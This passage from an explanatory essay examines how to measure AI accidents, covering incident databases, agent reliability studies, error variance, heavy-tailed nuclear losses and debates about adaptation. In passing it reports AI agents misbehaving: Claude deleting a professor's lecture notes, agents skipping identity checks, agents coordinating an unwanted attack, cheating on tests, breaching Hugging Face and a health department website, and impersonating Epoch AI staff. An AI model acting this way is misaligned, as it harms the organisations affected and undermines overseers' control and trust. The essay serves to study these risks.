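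Neither source counts accidents separately from misuse. Of 17 entries in the OECD's monitor dated 9 or 10 November, only three or four describe accidents. In one, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them. Five of the 17 are about scams, hacking or cheating in exams. The rest include job cuts at the airline Qantas and Norway's restrictions on new data centres.

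The totals also don't measure severity. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka, hurting nobody, and one for the Taiwanese scammers, who allegedly took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. Severity ratings would help if people agreed on them, but MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts rated the harms in ten incidents and reached only "fair" agreement. Their score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

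Press coverage affects both collections. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases, so it may miss accidents in places reporters rarely visit. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this is only weak reassurance because the amount of AI news doesn't measure AI use.

The most serious problem is the lack of a count of uses. Without one, it is impossible to tell from the incident count whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the 55% rise in incidents would mean a 22% fall in incidents per use, but if use rose by only 20%, it would mean a 29% rise.

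Companies can measure failures better because they can see their users' conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and estimated how often the answers broke OpenAI's rules. The estimate covers only the failures that OpenAI's automatic labelling detects.

In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported experiencing an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures don't show a general surge in accidents, though organisations may not notice or admit every incident.

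### Does reliability keep pace with ability?

Experiments can measure failures per use directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline, such as issuing refunds. It attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail. They also asked each model how confident it was that it had succeeded.

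One of their measures is how consistently a model succeeds or fails at the same task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its score is

(2*p* − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

A model that always fails gets full marks because its failures are predictable. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60% of a firm's tasks, and another has a 60% chance of success at every task. The firm can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but not from the second, which could fail at any of them.

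The researchers combined consistency with scores for how well a model handles changed conditions and how well its confidence matches its results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small gains in reliability. On the general tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

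Failures per use can fall a lot even when the reliability score barely rises. An agent with 16.7% accuracy fails at 83% of its tasks, and one with 80% accuracy fails at 20%. The reliability score is designed to exclude this improvement, and weak agents already score high on it, partly because they fail so consistently.

Rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, are more relevant to accidents, and more accurate agents committed fewer of them in these tests. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about 33% of tasks and the most accurate in about 1%. But the severity of violations showed no clear link with accuracy. Two agents with almost identical accuracy, about 79% and 80%, had severity scores near opposite ends of the range. The best agents broke so few rules that their severity scores are rough, and another AI model did the judging.

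The most accurate agent was also poor at recognising its own mistakes. When paired with a task it got wrong, a task it got right had a 54% chance of being the one it was more confident about, barely better than chance. A company that relied on this agent to pass doubtful cases to a person would miss many of its failures.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why they might be wrong to expect poor reliability to hold agents back. If reliability kept improving in a straight line, agents would become perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before consistency stops mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that does 1,000 tasks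 a day still gets about one of them wrong.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and ends before the models of autumn 2026. There is also some evidence that an upgrade can make things worse. Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about four percentage points worse than GPT-5.5 on 711 office tasks, although it did better on most public tests of agents. On tasks where the older model reliably succeeded and the newer ones reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures came from an unnecessary action or a wrong value written to a database. These failures are the most likely to do damage, since an agent that only fails to find a file changes nothing.

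### Erratic errors and consistent ones

Two models can make equally large errors in different ways. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 50 mg and a hospital asks a chatbot for the dose many times. The average squared error is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from 50 mg, plus the variance, which measures how much the answers differ from one another.

| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
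|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 mg | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Half 40 mg, half 60 mg | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Half 30 mg, half 50 mg | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the last column "error-incoherence". They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would show up as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and each model usually answered each question at least 30 times.

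In every comparison, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The longer attempts were much more erratic, even though they were about as accurate.

Larger versions of Qwen3 were less erratic than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. Their bias on hard questions fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

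Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will sometimes misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, repeating a task and combining the results could prevent many failures. In their test with o4-mini, averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of the error. But an agent can't average irreversible actions such as deleting a database, so repetition helps only if the agent works on copies or plans several times before it acts.

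The paper's evidence is good for questions with a known right answer, but much weaker for real accidents. A high share of error due to variance doesn't show that errors are frequent or harmful. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks rewarded more or less what people wanted, and worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together for days on an attack that nobody wanted. They had a mistaken reason for the attack, but their behaviour was far from random. Vaid's agents were also consistent, with 94% cheating after seeing an accepted cheat.

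### How bad could the worst accident be?

Failures per use and the number of uses determine how many accidents happen, but a few accidents may cause most of the total damage, in which case the losses are called heavy-tailed. Wealth, for example, is heavy-tailed because one billionaire could greatly raise the average wealth of a small town, while human height isn't because no single person could noticeably raise the average height of a city.

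Nuclear accidents are an extreme example. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compared the costs of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined, or about 83% of the total. The researchers found that, for accidents after Three Mile Island costing more than $20 million, the share that cost more than *x* is roughly

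(20 million / *x*)^α

with α between 0.5 and 0.6. Taking α as 0.55 gives:

| Cost above | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 28% |
| $2 billion | 8% |
| $20 billion | 2.2% |
| $200 billion | 0.6% |

Accidents in each row cost ten times as much as those in the row before but are only about 3.5 times as rare, so the rarest accidents do the most damage in total.

Wheatley and colleagues also found that costly accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, and that the typical accident cost about 3.5 times less after Three Mile Island than before it. But the heavy tail also appeared after Three Mile Island, so an industry can have fewer and milder accidents in most years and still be exposed to a larger disaster. By contrast, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting, in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), found few or no signs that the industry had learned from its accidents. Researchers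 still disagree about the trend after six decades of nuclear power, so a few years of experience with AI agents is unlikely to give a clear answer.

A short accident record provides little information about the worst case. Given the figures in the table, there is an 80% chance that none of ten accidents in a row exceeds $20 billion. Someone who had seen only ten smaller accidents would probably think one that large was impossible, or at least would have no way to estimate its likelihood. The record for AI is even less informative, because most of it comes from models that companies have already replaced.

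Nobody has good enough data to tell whether AI accidents have a heavy tail. A heavy tail wouldn't be surprising, because a single flaw can affect every copy of a model at once and an agent's mistake can spread through connected systems. But many agents have no access to anything very valuable.

Limits on damage are most useful when a few rare accidents can be far larger than the rest. Lowering a cap on the cost of a nuclear accident from $200 billion to $2 billion would reduce the cost of only 8% of the accidents in the table, but the average cost would fall from about $2.8 billion to about $330 million. A company can likewise limit the damage an AI agent could do by restricting what it can access, without first estimating how likely the worst case is.

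### When AI works and something else breaks

AI can contribute to accidents without failing. From 11 to 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years.

The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Many people suspected that AI had caused the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch software flaws that AI had found.

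Patches can cause outages because they change software that other software depends on. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A firm that installs 20 patches a month would have an outage about once every four years. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the firm installs 200 patches a month, it would have two or three outages a year, and more if it tests patches less in order to keep up. Leaving the flaws unpatched may be worse, since attackers can use AI to find them too.

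The NSA's outage is only one case, so we can't tell from it how common such outages are, but it shows a gap in methods that measure failures per use. An AI system that correctly finds 1,000 flaws has passed its test, and nobody would count an outage that follows as a failure of the AI.

### Do large impacts imply large accidents?

Some people argue from the scale of AI's effects without relying on accident statistics. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets the reasoning out in five steps:

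1. Advanced AI is likely to have a large impact compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term future.
3. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects on the future are more worth influencing.
4. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but people currently seem able to influence AI.
5. Advanced AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

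The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion is about where people should direct their efforts. A technology could transform the world mostly for the better and still be worth influencing. Concluding that there will be large accidents would also require showing that a substantial part of the impact will be harmful and unintended. The fourth step is also in tension with the claim that accidents are hard to avoid, because if nobody could do anything about them, AI would be a poor choice for people who want to influence the future.

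AI Impacts lists several objections of its own. For example, it is unclear what counts as one development, because people could treat AI as a single thing or as thousands of small improvements. It is also unclear whether to compare AI's impact with a world without AI or with a world that stays as it is now. And a rule about scale works better for dismissing trivial matters than for comparing large ones. Someone could use it to decide not to spend half an hour choosing jam, but would find it harder to use when deciding whether to work on AI or on better government.

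The argument gives some support to the fifth premise, that powerful systems cause large accidents. A system can't do much damage if it has little effect on anything, so a large impact is necessary for a large accident. But a large impact isn't sufficient, as the safety record of airliners shows.

### Will there be time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. ("Normal" here is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents.) They accept that AI will have a large impact but expect it to come slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption takes longest because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which took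 decades.

They also point out that many people can use a technology without relying on it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In fields such as medicine, they expect safety rules to slow adoption further. If they are right, the number of uses and the damage per failure will grow gradually, and society can learn from small accidents before it depends on AI for anything critical.

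Some evidence from 2026 supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Rabanser and colleagues think unreliability helps explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects. This isn't independent confirmation, because Kapoor and Narayanan are among those colleagues. In a survey by the assessment company SHL, included in the OECD's monitor, 19.1% of American workers who had lost their jobs to AI said their employers later asked them to return. People have also responded quickly to some accidents. Toyooka suspended its driverless buses on the day of the crash. In November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator, five months after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website.

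But slow adoption gives less protection than the essay suggests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so the accident didn't depend on customers adopting it. AI companies use their own models long before most other organisations do, and with fewer of the safeguards that customers get.

A hospital that waits ten years before using agents avoids accidents with its own agents, but other people's agents can still reach its website. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian health department chose to run the agents that broke into their systems. An organisation that uses no AI also still has to patch the flaws that AI finds in its software.

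Adaptation can also be slower than a few quick responses suggest. By October 2026, OpenAI and AISI had explained how agents under test reached outsiders in July. In three events in late October, according to the AI Incident Database, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI had not approved the first event, and Trajectory Labs had not warned it.
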